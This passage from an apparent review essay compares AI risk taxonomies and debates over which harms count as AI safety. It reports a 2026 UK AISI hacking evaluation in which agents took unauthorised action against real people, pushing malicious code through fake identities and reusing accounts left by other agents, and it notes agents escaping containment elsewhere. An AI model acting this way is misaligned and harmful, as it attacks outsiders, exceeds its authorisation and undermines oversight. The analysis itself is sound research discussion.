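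AI might have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to find submarines and mobile missiles, a state might fear losing its weapons and escalate first in a crisis. This could lead to a war in which no AI is used.

The broader the definition of an accident, the fewer harms are left for the structural category. Zwetsloot and Dafoe count something as an accident only if the AI system behaves in an unintended way. If any unintended harm counted, the railways' part in the First World War would be an accident too.

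Their counterfactual test is better. In an accident or a case of misuse, the chance of harm could be greatly reduced if one person behaved differently, but in a structural case the risk would change little. Suppose five companies are rushing out similar products, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of testing its own properly. The chance that at least one skips the tests is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. Making one company perfectly careful lowers this only to 59 per cent, whereas a rule that raises all five to 95 per cent lowers it to 23 per cent.

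Zwetsloot and Dafoe also apply the idea to Uber's crash in Tempe. They write that engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. The engineers also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. The pressure was real, but the crash meets the counterfactual test rather poorly, because one chief executive who guaranteed the unit's future, or one manager who insisted on the brakes, could have removed much of the danger.

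They proposed structure, however, as a perspective to use alongside the other two, and they wanted analysts to look for incentives behind apparent accidents and misuse as well. Later lists made structure a separate heading. Anyone using such a list has to put the Uber crash under one heading, even if an engineering error and market pressure both contributed to it.

### Catastrophes by source

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) has four categories of risk, each with a different type of cause. Malicious use is intentional, an AI race is structural, organisational risks are accidental, and rogue AIs are internal, because the trouble comes from the system itself. The paper illustrates malicious use with a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a system for designing medicines to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, it had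 generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose different remedies for each category. For malicious use, they suggest restricting access to the most dangerous models and making developers legally liable. For AI races, they suggest safety regulation and international coordination. They also recommend audits and better information security within organisations, and technical research on rogue AIs.

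"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" leaves out small harms because its subject is catastrophe, and it selects sources of risk that "warrant intervention". The boundaries between these sources are loose. The paper puts the theft of a model under organisational risks, although the thief is a malicious actor. Under malicious use, it discusses a well-meaning team that publishes a biology model, because someone else might turn the model into a weapon. Both choices make sense if the aim is to identify who can prevent the harm.

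### A tree of accountability

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, wanted categories that would cover every case of harm to a whole society. They borrowed from fault trees, in which engineers start with an outcome they want to avoid and divide up its possible causes until every cause is covered. Critch and Krueger had used a similar series of questions three years earlier, but only for misaligned prepotent systems.

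1. Is one group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for creating the technology? If not, the type is diffusion of responsibility.
2. If so, did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, it was "bigger than expected".
3. If they did, did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? If not, it was "worse than expected".
4. If they expected the risk, did they intend the technology to harm anyone? If not, the type is willful indifference.
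5. If they intended harm, were they mainly acting for a state? The answer separates state weaponization from criminal weaponization.

Critch and Russell acknowledge that a taxonomy can easily cover every harm. Sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would do so, but nobody would learn anything from it. They chose to sort by accountability because it bears on where to look for new risks and which policies might work.

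The category "diffusion of responsibility" also corrects an older scheme by Roman Yampolskiy, which assumed that a system's creators share one intention. In one of Critch and Russell's stories, employers use a free algorithm to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested. Some of those applicants can't find work and steal to live. The police use the same algorithm and arrest more of the unemployed, which provides evidence that its predictions were right. The result is a permanent class of outcasts that nobody in the story intended to create.

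Willful indifference covers harms that fit poorly under either accident or misuse. For example, a company may know that its product is making people ill and keep selling it for the profit. The company does not want people to be ill, but "accident" is too lenient a word for a side effect it has already factored into its decision.

The questions concern only the creators, so even a mass fraud that a criminal commits with somebody else's model counts as unintended harm. It belongs under one of the three middle types, depending on what the creators foresaw. There is also no type for an AI system that pursues its own aims. Critch and Russell don't deny that this could happen, but they thought most papers on extinction had concentrated on a single misaligned system, and they wanted to broaden the subject.

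### The categories in company and government documents

In a 2025 paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as skilled people at most mental work), Google DeepMind divides risks into four categories. Misuse occurs when a user instructs a system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. Misalignment occurs when a system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. A mistake occurs when a system causes harm without knowing it, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs repair. Structural risks arise from interactions among several people, organisations or systems, where correcting only one of them would not have prevented the harm.

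The DeepMind team addresses only misuse and misalignment. It leaves out mistakes because it expects ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to make severe ones unlikely. Leveson's followers would doubt that prediction, since they think ordinary testing of parts fails in complex systems. The team leaves out structural risks because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer cannot easily supply. Even someone who fears structural risks most could accept this reason, since it is about the division of labour.

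The International AI Safety Report uses three headings in both its 2025 and 2026 editions: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliable answers and loss of control, so the heading combines DeepMind's categories of mistakes and misalignment. In 2025 the systemic risks included damage to the environment, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition concentrates on emerging risks at the frontier of AI's abilities, and its systemic chapters cover jobs and human autonomy. The environment was left out because the experts had a narrower brief, not because the risk to it had fallen.

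| List | Somebody intends the harm | A system or organisation goes wrong | Nobody in particular is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Organisational risks, rogue AIs | AI race |
| Critch and Russell | Criminal and state weaponization | Bigger or worse than expected | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Google DeepMind | Misuse | Misalignment, mistakes | Structural risks |
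| International AI Safety Report | Malicious use | Malfunctions | Systemic risks |

Critch and Russell's willful indifference has no column of its own here, because the other three lists have no equivalent.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, also refers to "systemic risks", but uses the term differently, for risks that are specific to advanced capabilities and have a significant impact. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* lists the Code's four named risks as cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the International AI Safety Report, most of these would be malicious use, loss of control would be a malfunction, and none would be systemic. The Code also takes into account how fast a risk develops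 and how hard it would be to reverse, so a single terrorist with a capable model could pose a systemic risk under the Code.

That choice follows from the AI Act, which places these duties on companies whose models have high-impact capabilities. A company can test whether its model helps people make a nerve agent, but it cannot determine a whole industry's effect on wages by testing one model. The Code's categories therefore partly reflect what a regulator can reasonably ask one company to measure.

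These lists mostly sort the same problems differently. The structural category is an exception because it depends on the claim, which could be false, that correcting any one actor would leave the danger in place. Gradual disempowerment is the extreme version of that claim.

### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI agents could hack. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, it ran seven models 122 times on simulated computer networks. Each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure what the models could do at their best.

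In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test, then used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being alert.

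AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. The behaviour had begun on 25 July.

The instructions were also faulty in some runs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that, according to Anthropic, the model had been told that the intended route to the answer was off limits, which made the challenge very difficult or impossible to solve within the rules.

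### Explaining the attack

Constantin quotes Anthropic's verdict, "a serious failure of alignment". Misalignment means a system pursuing aims that its designers or users did not intend, and neither Anthropic nor AISI wanted an attack on a stranger's software. Comparing the models supports this reading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of 35 runs, and the other five models took none in the remaining 44. If the test's design were the whole explanation, the rates should have been more similar, though it would help to know how the faulty instructions were distributed among the models.

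The agent might have believed that everyone it met was part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied this at AISI by replaying the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. An honest misunderstanding should have ended once the model was told that its targets were real, but according to Constantin, it still attacked.

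There is also a strong case that the testers made a mistake. The agents had an open connection, no filters and no specific instruction to leave outsiders alone. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets under those conditions. AISI admits that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour. But it also reports that an agent acted this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly, so faulty instructions cannot explain every case.

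An organisational explanation starts earlier, with how the institute came to run such a test. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for older models and did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. Its staff caught the agent through general security monitoring, because nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying, "You just don't test without monitoring." Hobbhahn, also quoted there, defended the experiment as good science and reasonable practice, but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been in place from the start.

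Other organisations had similar trouble that summer, but Martin distinguishes the cases. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, tests by Anthropic and Meta were accidentally connected to the internet, and AISI's connection was deliberate. In four incidents that Anthropic reviewed, the same outside partner had built the evaluations, and Claude had been told that it had no internet access. Permissive testing was common practice, so replacing one careless employee would not have solved the problem. But AISI could tighten its tests on its own, and it already controlled network access closely in its other evaluations. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, this looks only weakly like a structural failure and more like a failure of organisations that had copied one another's habits.

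Each list would classify the July test a little differently:

| List | Likely classification | What the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident, with incentives to examine | Whether one tester could have prevented it |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rogue AI and organisational risk | Whether the model or the precautions get more attention |
| Critch and Russell | Outside the tree, since society suffered no harm | What the creators expected, had the harm been large |
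| Google DeepMind | Misalignment or mistake | Whether the model knew that nobody wanted the attack |
| International AI Safety Report | Malfunction | Little, because the heading covers both |
| EU Code | Cyber offence or loss of control | Whether the attack or the lack of authority matters more |

Critch and Russell's tree has no separate place for people who foresee a risk, take precautions and get the precautions wrong. If the malicious code had spread and crippled thousands of businesses, the tree would classify the harm as willful indifference, because Anthropic foresaw the danger but did not intend harm. It plainly knew its models could be dangerous at hacking, since it releases them with safeguards against that. Willful indifference is a strangely harsh description of a company that lent its model to a government for safety testing.

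Several causes together best explain the attack in the July test. The model's tendency to attack was a failure of alignment. AISI's instructions and open connection gave the model an opportunity to act on that tendency, and the opportunity lasted three days because AISI did not update its precautions. Correcting any one of these problems might well have prevented the attack.

### Responsibility and remedies

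If the incident is called misalignment, the developer is mainly responsible and training is the obvious remedy. Newer models attacked less in the October analyses. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training might have helped, while AISI could not rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). This factual dispute matters because training is a remedy only if it also changes what agents do outside tests.

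Newer models are not always safer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. No real person was at risk in these tests, because another AI model simulated everything.

If the incident was a tester's mistake, the institute is responsible and should limit what its agents can reach. AISI has chosen this remedy. It now requires a positive reason for internet access, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. An agent cut off from the internet may show less of what a human attacker could do with it, but these limits have a great advantage over training because they work without anyone having to determine what the model was thinking. AISI (2026) wrote in October that test environments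 must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

Calling the AISI incident an organisational failure shifts attention to managers and the rules they work under. The Record reported that the incidents raised questions about liability, disclosure and containment across the industry. AISI disclosed its incident within about a week and planned an outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A less open tester might have kept quiet. A reporting law would make disclosure depend less on the tester's character, but it would have to cover government testers such as AISI as well as companies.

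Both organisations stressed different causes at different times. In August, Anthropic said the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By October it was blaming its own model's alignment. Anthropic had not finished its investigation when it made the first statement, so it was not necessarily trying to shift attention to the tester. Anthropic's later verdict and AISI's admissions about its own test are more credible because they went against each organisation's interest.

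Lawmakers can assign duties without first agreeing on a single label for a harm. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires an assessment of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" (Irigoyen, Daza et al., 2026, *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*). A provider can therefore have a duty to prepare for somebody else's bad intentions. The same approach would suit the July test. The developer would have a duty to train the model well, and the tester would have a duty to contain it in case the training had failed. A list that classifies harms by cause doesn't settle who is responsible for preventing them.

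### Intention when systems act for themselves

The boundary between accident and misuse depends on intent. Critics can object that this works for tools but much less well for agents that choose their own methods. Someone who fires a gun has decided where to point it, but someone who tells an agent to get a rival's prices may not know, or want to know, whether it will read the rival's website or break into the rival's computers. If the agent breaks in, the result is neither quite an accident nor quite misuse.

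Asking about the agent's intention instead does not help much either. DeepMind's division between misalignment and mistakes requires judging what a system knew. In AISI's simulated replays of the July test, the model's written reasoning pointed to a mistake, but its answers to direct questions pointed to misalignment. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

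That is a sensible rule for evaluators, but it can go too far. An actor who stabs a colleague with what should be a stage knife is not a murderer if somebody has swapped the blade, but deserves much less sympathy after seeing that the edge is sharp and inventing a reason to think it must be rubber. Evaluators need to examine how good the model's reasons were, as Järviniemi and colleagues did, and should not treat its stated belief as decisive either way.

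Human intention still matters because people and models respond to different measures. The threat of prison may deter a criminal, while retraining may change a model's behavior. The DeepMind team separates misuse from misalignment because protecting a system against bad users takes different work from protecting people against a bad system. The distinction hardly matters for containment, because a closed network connection stops an agent equally well whether it is misaligned, confused or directed by a malicious user.

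*Dimensional Characterization* answers part of the objection by describing each risk along several dimensions instead of giving it one label. These include intent, entity (whether the risk comes from people, AI or both), and whether a system fails at something people want or succeeds at something they do not want. On these dimensions, no person intended the July attack, and it came from an AI system that succeeded at something people did not want. This description is more informative than "accident", and it shows that a more capable model would not have been safer.

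The scheme still doesn't specify whose intent counts when an AI system acts on its own. Its remedies for intentional harm include checking customers' identities and detecting malicious users, but at AISI there was no malicious user to stop.

Intention is even harder to locate when several agents act together. During the July test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found the accounts and used them. AISI had set up the runs as independent tests, and no person had planned a joint operation. The first agent could not have known which later agents would respond, and those agents had no part in creating the accounts. There may have been no single intention behind the result, but an investigator could still prevent it from happening again by stopping separate runs from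 leaving each other messages.

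## Which harms count as safety harms

People who sort AI safety problems by cause assume that everyone can recognise a harm. A self-driving car that kills a pedestrian is an easy case. A chatbot that works badly in Javanese is harder, and so is a data centre that draws heavily on a town's fresh water. Researchers who agree on the facts of both cases may still disagree about whether either is an AI safety problem. Where the boundary between AI safety and AI ethics falls depends largely on what "harm" covers.

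### Six areas of harm from language models

*Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) identifies 21 risks. The DeepMind team held workshops to work out what could go wrong, then searched the literature of several disciplines for anything it had missed. It grouped the risks into six areas and marked each as "observed" if it had already appeared in language models, or "anticipated" if it had not. Slattery and colleagues later used these areas as the first draft of the domain half of their database, described in *The AI risk repository* (2024).

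| Area | An example observed by 2022 | Other risks in the area |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23 per cent of test cases | Insults, poor performance in some languages |
| Information hazards | GPT-2 gave out people's phone numbers and email addresses | Correct guesses about someone's religion or health |
| Misinformation harms | A chatbot built on GPT-3 advised a fictitious patient to commit suicide | Bad legal advice, loss of trust in shared information |
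| Malicious uses | A student used GPT-3 to write convincing fake news | Malware, personalised scams, mass surveillance |
| Human–computer interaction harms | Voice assistants in South Korea described themselves as beautiful and hinted at subordination | Too much trust in a system that seems human |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Training the model Gopher emitted about as much carbon as 300 return flights for one passenger between London and New York | Worse jobs, lost income for artists |

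The team divides discrimination harms into two kinds. Allocational harm means that a group gets less than its fair share of something, such as jobs or loans. Representational harm means that a system demeans people or leaves them out, for example by defining a family as a married man and woman with their own child. Remedies for one harm can also make another worse. Filters that remove toxic language are more likely to misclassify what marginalised groups write, so a company that uses them to reduce hate speech can also silence the people whom hate speech targets.

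Two of the six areas, malicious uses and human–computer interaction, are defined by intent and by setting (a conversation) rather than by the kind of harm. A false claim about a vaccine therefore belongs under misinformation if the model made it by mistake, but under malicious uses if a propagandist asked for it, although the reader is equally misled.

The list covers only the operation of language models, so it leaves out the working conditions of the people who label training data, which Raji and Dobbe count as a harm. Its labour harms are limited to inequality and job quality. For instance, customer-service staff might end up checking a machine's answers all day, at a faster pace and with less human contact. The energy used in training is also officially out of scope, but the team cites it because most of the evidence on energy use concerned training. The team expected the energy used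 to run models to matter more in the end.

Scope also explains why there is no heading for systems that escape human control. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a longer report on the same work, excluded risks that depend on superintelligence or on abilities several years away, and referred readers to the literature on existential risk.

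### Harms from a system that works as intended

Some of these harms fit easily into the training lists. A model that repeats stereotypes or leaks a phone number from its training text has done what its objective rewarded, so the fault lies in the objective. The 2018 and 2021 schemes therefore put fairness under specification and alignment, respectively.

Environmental damage and the loss of decent jobs count as safety harms only if safety includes harms from a system that works as intended. A data centre uses the same energy whether the model's answers are good or bad, and decent jobs may be lost precisely because a model answers customers well.

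Safety engineers would count pollution as a safety harm more readily than many AI safety researchers do. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from the engineers' usual concept of safety, which covers harm to health, property and the environment. They argue that in AI this concept has undergone "concept creep", the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated aggression by a stronger child and now includes adults shunning a colleague. Safety in AI, they say, has expanded to new kinds of harm (systemic injustice and existential risk) and to milder ones, such as emotional distress caused by a chatbot.

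Existential risk looks odd on this list of newer safety harms, since extinction would be the largest possible harm to human health. Fearnley and Habli include it because the term also covers the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create value. That reason applies well to gradual disempowerment but hardly at all to a disaster that kills everyone. Still, their history shows that researchers in both AI ethics and existential risk have stretched the word "safety" beyond its ordinary sense, although it is common to think that only those in AI ethics did.

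### Three conceptions of AI safety

The history of a word does not settle how people ought to use it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three possible answers:

- **The Safety Conception:** a research project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems.
- **The Catastrophic Conception:** AI safety deals only or mainly with catastrophic harms from future systems.
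- **The Engineering Conception:** work belongs to AI safety to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that researchers say they accept the Safety Conception but often act on one of the other conceptions. Their evidence for what researchers say is weaker than they suggest. They cite Amodei and colleagues and CSET, but both define the field by "unintended" behaviour, which leaves out misuse. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits its definition of safety in the same way. Wikipedia's definition, which mentions accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, comes closest to the Safety Conception.

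As evidence of a narrower practice, Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the same Wikipedia article describes the field as particularly concerned with existential risk. They also quote Hendrycks and colleagues' emphasis in 2021 on "long-term and long-tail risks". But a field can emphasise these risks and still define safety harms broadly. A 2024 study of the community by Ahmed and colleagues is better evidence. It found that AI safety practitioners were generally interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events.

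The Catastrophic Conception may well describe one community's practice but misdescribe what journals publish. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, which includes an agent's resistance to correction. The review probably understates the interest in catastrophe, because it searched for the word "robust", which brings in many ordinary statistics papers, and left out the online forums where many people worried about extinction publish.

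### Two purposes for a definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept of AI safety would be best. They want a definition that explains why the field's central research projects belong together and helps reduce the harm AI does.

On explanation, they argue that the Catastrophic Conception would arbitrarily exclude much central work. Most technical research consists of experiments on present models, and methods such as interpretability have no special connection with catastrophe. Language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason: their training text contained both. The Engineering Conception would instead wrongly exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents have reason to seek power. They say that any definition broader than the Safety Conception would include projects with no common aim.

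The shared causes are a strong argument against a sharp border between small and large harms, but a weaker argument that everything on one side of a border must have the same name. For example, cooking fires and forest fires involve the same chemistry, but different people fight them.

To compare how well the conceptions reduce harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organised around one of them. The community built on the Safety Conception ranks projects only by how much harm each is expected to prevent, and governments choose which of its experts to consult only by their relevant knowledge. The other two communities rule out some useful projects and experts in advance, so they are likely to prevent less harm.

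This comparison is lopsided because it assumes a community that ranks its projects perfectly, which guarantees that the community does well. A broad definition only determines which projects count as safety work, and people can still choose among them by following fashion or grant money. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also make the more practical arguments that researchers can test work on present systems more easily, and that requiring such work to promise benefits for future systems favours those who already believe in the catastrophe. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that linking safety with existential risk may lead people who doubt the predictions to resist safety measures altogether. These arguments support a broader field, but nobody has tested how much harm it would prevent.

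### Wrongs that may harm nobody

Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not count every moral question about AI as a safety question. They exclude much of the work on legitimate power, recourse and fairness because it does not aim to reduce harm. All three topics are hard cases for their definition.

Suppose a city lets a company's model decide appeals against parking fines. The model is faster and more accurate than the clerks were, and drivers are better off. A resident can still object that nobody elected the company or can vote it out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would treat this as a question of legitimacy, outside AI safety, although they include the private concentration of power among safety topics, presumably because of the damage it can do. This line is difficult to hold, because the comfortable but powerless future that Kulveit and colleagues fear is a safety problem only if losing one's say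 is a harm in itself, and in that case the parking appeals are a very small safety problem too.

Algorithmic recourse means telling people how they could change or challenge an automated decision. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that its system would have approved her loan if her debts had been £2,000 lower. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that such work does not necessarily aim to reduce future harm, because the explanation is for the applicant and may not help anyone improve the model. But an applicant who gets her loan by overturning a wrongful refusal suffers less harm. Weidinger and colleagues likewise observe that opaque models can worsen discrimination by making recourse harder.

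Under the Safety Conception, whether a project counts as safety research depends on its aims, so the same recourse software could qualify in one laboratory but not in another. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a similar complaint about the Catastrophic Conception. Under that conception, two papers could report much the same experiments, and only the one that mentions future systems would count as safety research.

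Suppose a scholarship model takes five points off every applicant with a foreign surname, but this year the fund has enough money to give every applicant a scholarship. Nobody has lost anything, but most people would call the scoring unfair. In a footnote, Harding and Kirk-Giannini write that safety work assumes that an outcome is harmful and that people can measure whether it has happened. Research that questions either assumption will often fall outside the field.

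That footnote is hard to reconcile with Harding and Kirk-Giannini's main thesis, which counts representational harms as safety harms. The damage done by a narrow definition of "family" is very hard to measure. If an insulting score or definition counts as harm even when it leaves nobody worse off, the Safety Conception covers most of AI ethics. It excludes some of the topics they wanted to include if harm has to be measurable. Their definition does not specify what counts as harm, so much of the old dispute about "safety" can continue as a dispute about "harm".

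The same cases weaken the claim that no broader definition could be coherent. A field that studied both the harms and the wrongs people do with AI would cover all three cases and still have a clear enough subject.

### Breadth and priorities

People in a field that covers every harm still have to decide what to work on first, and they may have no common scale for comparing harms. Suppose a funder can fund only one of two projects. One will certainly prevent a thousand wrongful evictions. The other will reduce the chance of a disaster that kills eight billion people by one in ten million, which prevents 800 deaths on average. If that probability estimate could be off by a factor of a hundred in either direction, the average could be anywhere from 8 to 80,000 deaths. Telling the funder to choose the project that reduces harm the most would not help much. People in a field devoted to one outcome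 avoid this comparison because they have already agreed on what they want to prevent.

Extreme harms may also need different methods. Researchers can count the stereotypes in a released model's output, change the model and count again, but they cannot study a takeover by this kind of trial and error. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that harms from autonomous AI agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering. They use this to argue against the Engineering Conception, but it is also a reason to have specialists.

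Counting more harms as safety harms also risks diluting the term. Fearnley and Habli report that the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Paul Christiano worried that if companies used alignment techniques to make their models inoffensive, people annoyed by the models would come to think that alignment meant nothing more. Casper accepts this worry in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near-term applications*, but denies that work on existential safety is separate from work on present systems.

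Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear a different abuse, "safety-washing", in which companies talk about distant disasters while resisting effective regulation. Both fears seem reasonable, since a company can call itself safe under a narrow definition while neglecting discrimination, and can use a broad definition to present a chatbot's politeness as proof that it cares about humanity.

*"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, by a founding research director of the UK's AI institute, describes how people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015, apparently to make their concern respectable by including problems such as self-driving car crashes. This partly worked, but the newcomers diluted the term, so others popularised "existential safety" for the original concern. This history suggests that a broad field can contain a narrower one with its own name and priorities.

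Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply to the objection about priorities by arguing that a broad field would not neglect catastrophe but would stop giving it priority automatically. A field organised around the Safety Conception would still put work on catastrophic harms first if that work prevented more harm than other work. They suspect that it doesn't, in which case a field that favours it automatically prevents less harm than it could.

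This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the broad definition itself makes catastrophe a lower priority, but it doesn't help the funder, who still has to compare evictions with a one-in-ten-million chance. They also suspect that work on catastrophic harms would not take priority. That is a substantial claim about probabilities and values, and they do not defend it there. Someone who thinks a takeover is likely could accept their definition and still spend an entire budget on preventing one.

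The disagreement is therefore mostly about where to draw the boundary of a field or an organisation. Medicine can include both acne and plague because different people work on them with different budgets. Harding and Kirk-Giannini go further and say that AI companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams, but the case for specialists is much stronger on that question. Fearnley and Habli suggest that a broad meaning of safety is useful even without merging anything, because whoever writes a safety case then has to state which harms they considered and why those harms matter.

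### From Safety to Security

In less than two years, the UK government changed which harms it counts as safety harms. When it founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it promised in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* to explore risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to a complete loss of control. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) made societal impacts, including privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination, one of four priorities for testing. The others were abilities that could help malicious people, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of control.

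A parliamentary committee asked Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the AI Safety Summit, whether unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk. He answered, "I think it is a safety risk," according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023).

On 14 February 2025, the UK's Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute, founded under the previous government, the AI Security Institute. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

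In the same announcement, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". Both statements can be true only if the institute had been doing little about bias, whatever it had planned in 2023. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, gave that reading some support when he said the institute had focused on security from the start.

Kyle gave two different justifications in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said that the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and that they were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". Like the footnote about fairness, this limits safety to harms that people already agree on and can measure. Anyone who tests a model for bias has to choose a standard of fairness, and that choice is partly political. But testers also have to decide how much help with chemistry is too much, and that judgement isn't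 purely scientific either.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to the committee's chair that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. On this account, bias is still a harm, but the government has assigned it to others. However, the letter also ranks the institute's remaining subjects above bias by calling them the "most serious risks".

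Critics thought the change was more than a reallocation of work. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute interpreted the new partnership with a defence laboratory as a turn towards military and national security uses of AI, which it considers risky in themselves. The institute's former research director suggests a political motive for rebranding of this kind. He says the Trump administration and technology interests had associated "AI safety" with "wokeness" to dismiss it.

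The new remit matches none of the three conceptions. The Catastrophic Conception does not explain why the institute studies fraud, which is neither a catastrophe nor a future problem. The remit also still includes loss of control, although *AI Safety vs. AI Security* classes unintended harms like this as safety problems. The most likely explanation is that police forces, armed services and intelligence agencies already deal with most of the harms on the list, and that ministers consider loss of control serious enough to include.

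Whether the division of labour works depends on what the other programmes can do. In 2023 the government expected the institute to test for societal harms both before and after a model's release. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports developing remedies for bias, and that work does not require access to an unreleased model. Unless someone else in government has that access, officials may not learn about a new model's biases until the public does.

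## How far ahead the harm is expected

Arguments about which harms count as safety harms often become arguments about when those harms are expected. Writers tend to call data privacy, biased algorithms and self-driving car crashes "near-term" problems, and the dangers of AI far more capable than people "long-term" ones. The Catastrophic Conception, which ties AI safety to future systems, relies on the same division.

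By 2016 the division had produced two camps. Baum (2016) reported that many people in AI disliked talk of superintelligence, because the technology of the time was nowhere close to it and was already causing other problems. Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft, called the subject "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, named the camps "presentist" and "futurist". He suggested that their disagreement mattered less than whether people developed AI out of intellectual curiosity or for the good of society.

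Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, also called the divide a mistake. They argued that people worried about the distant future should follow present-day work, because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could change what happens later. People worried about present harms could in turn use the other camp's forecasts and contingency plans. Suppose a law makes hospitals record every automated decision so that patients can challenge it. The same kind of record would later help someone find out what a much more powerful agent did.

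*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI systems may also make other existential risks worse, but it leaves it to later research to estimate how likely this is. If the argument is right, some work on present harms also helps to prevent extinction.

### Four questions behind two words

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that the labels themselves cause confusion, because they mix four questions:

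- **Capabilities:** does the problem come from AI that exists now, or from much more advanced AI?
- **Impacts:** do the effects arrive immediately or far in the future?
- **Certainty:** do researchers understand the problem well, or is it speculative?
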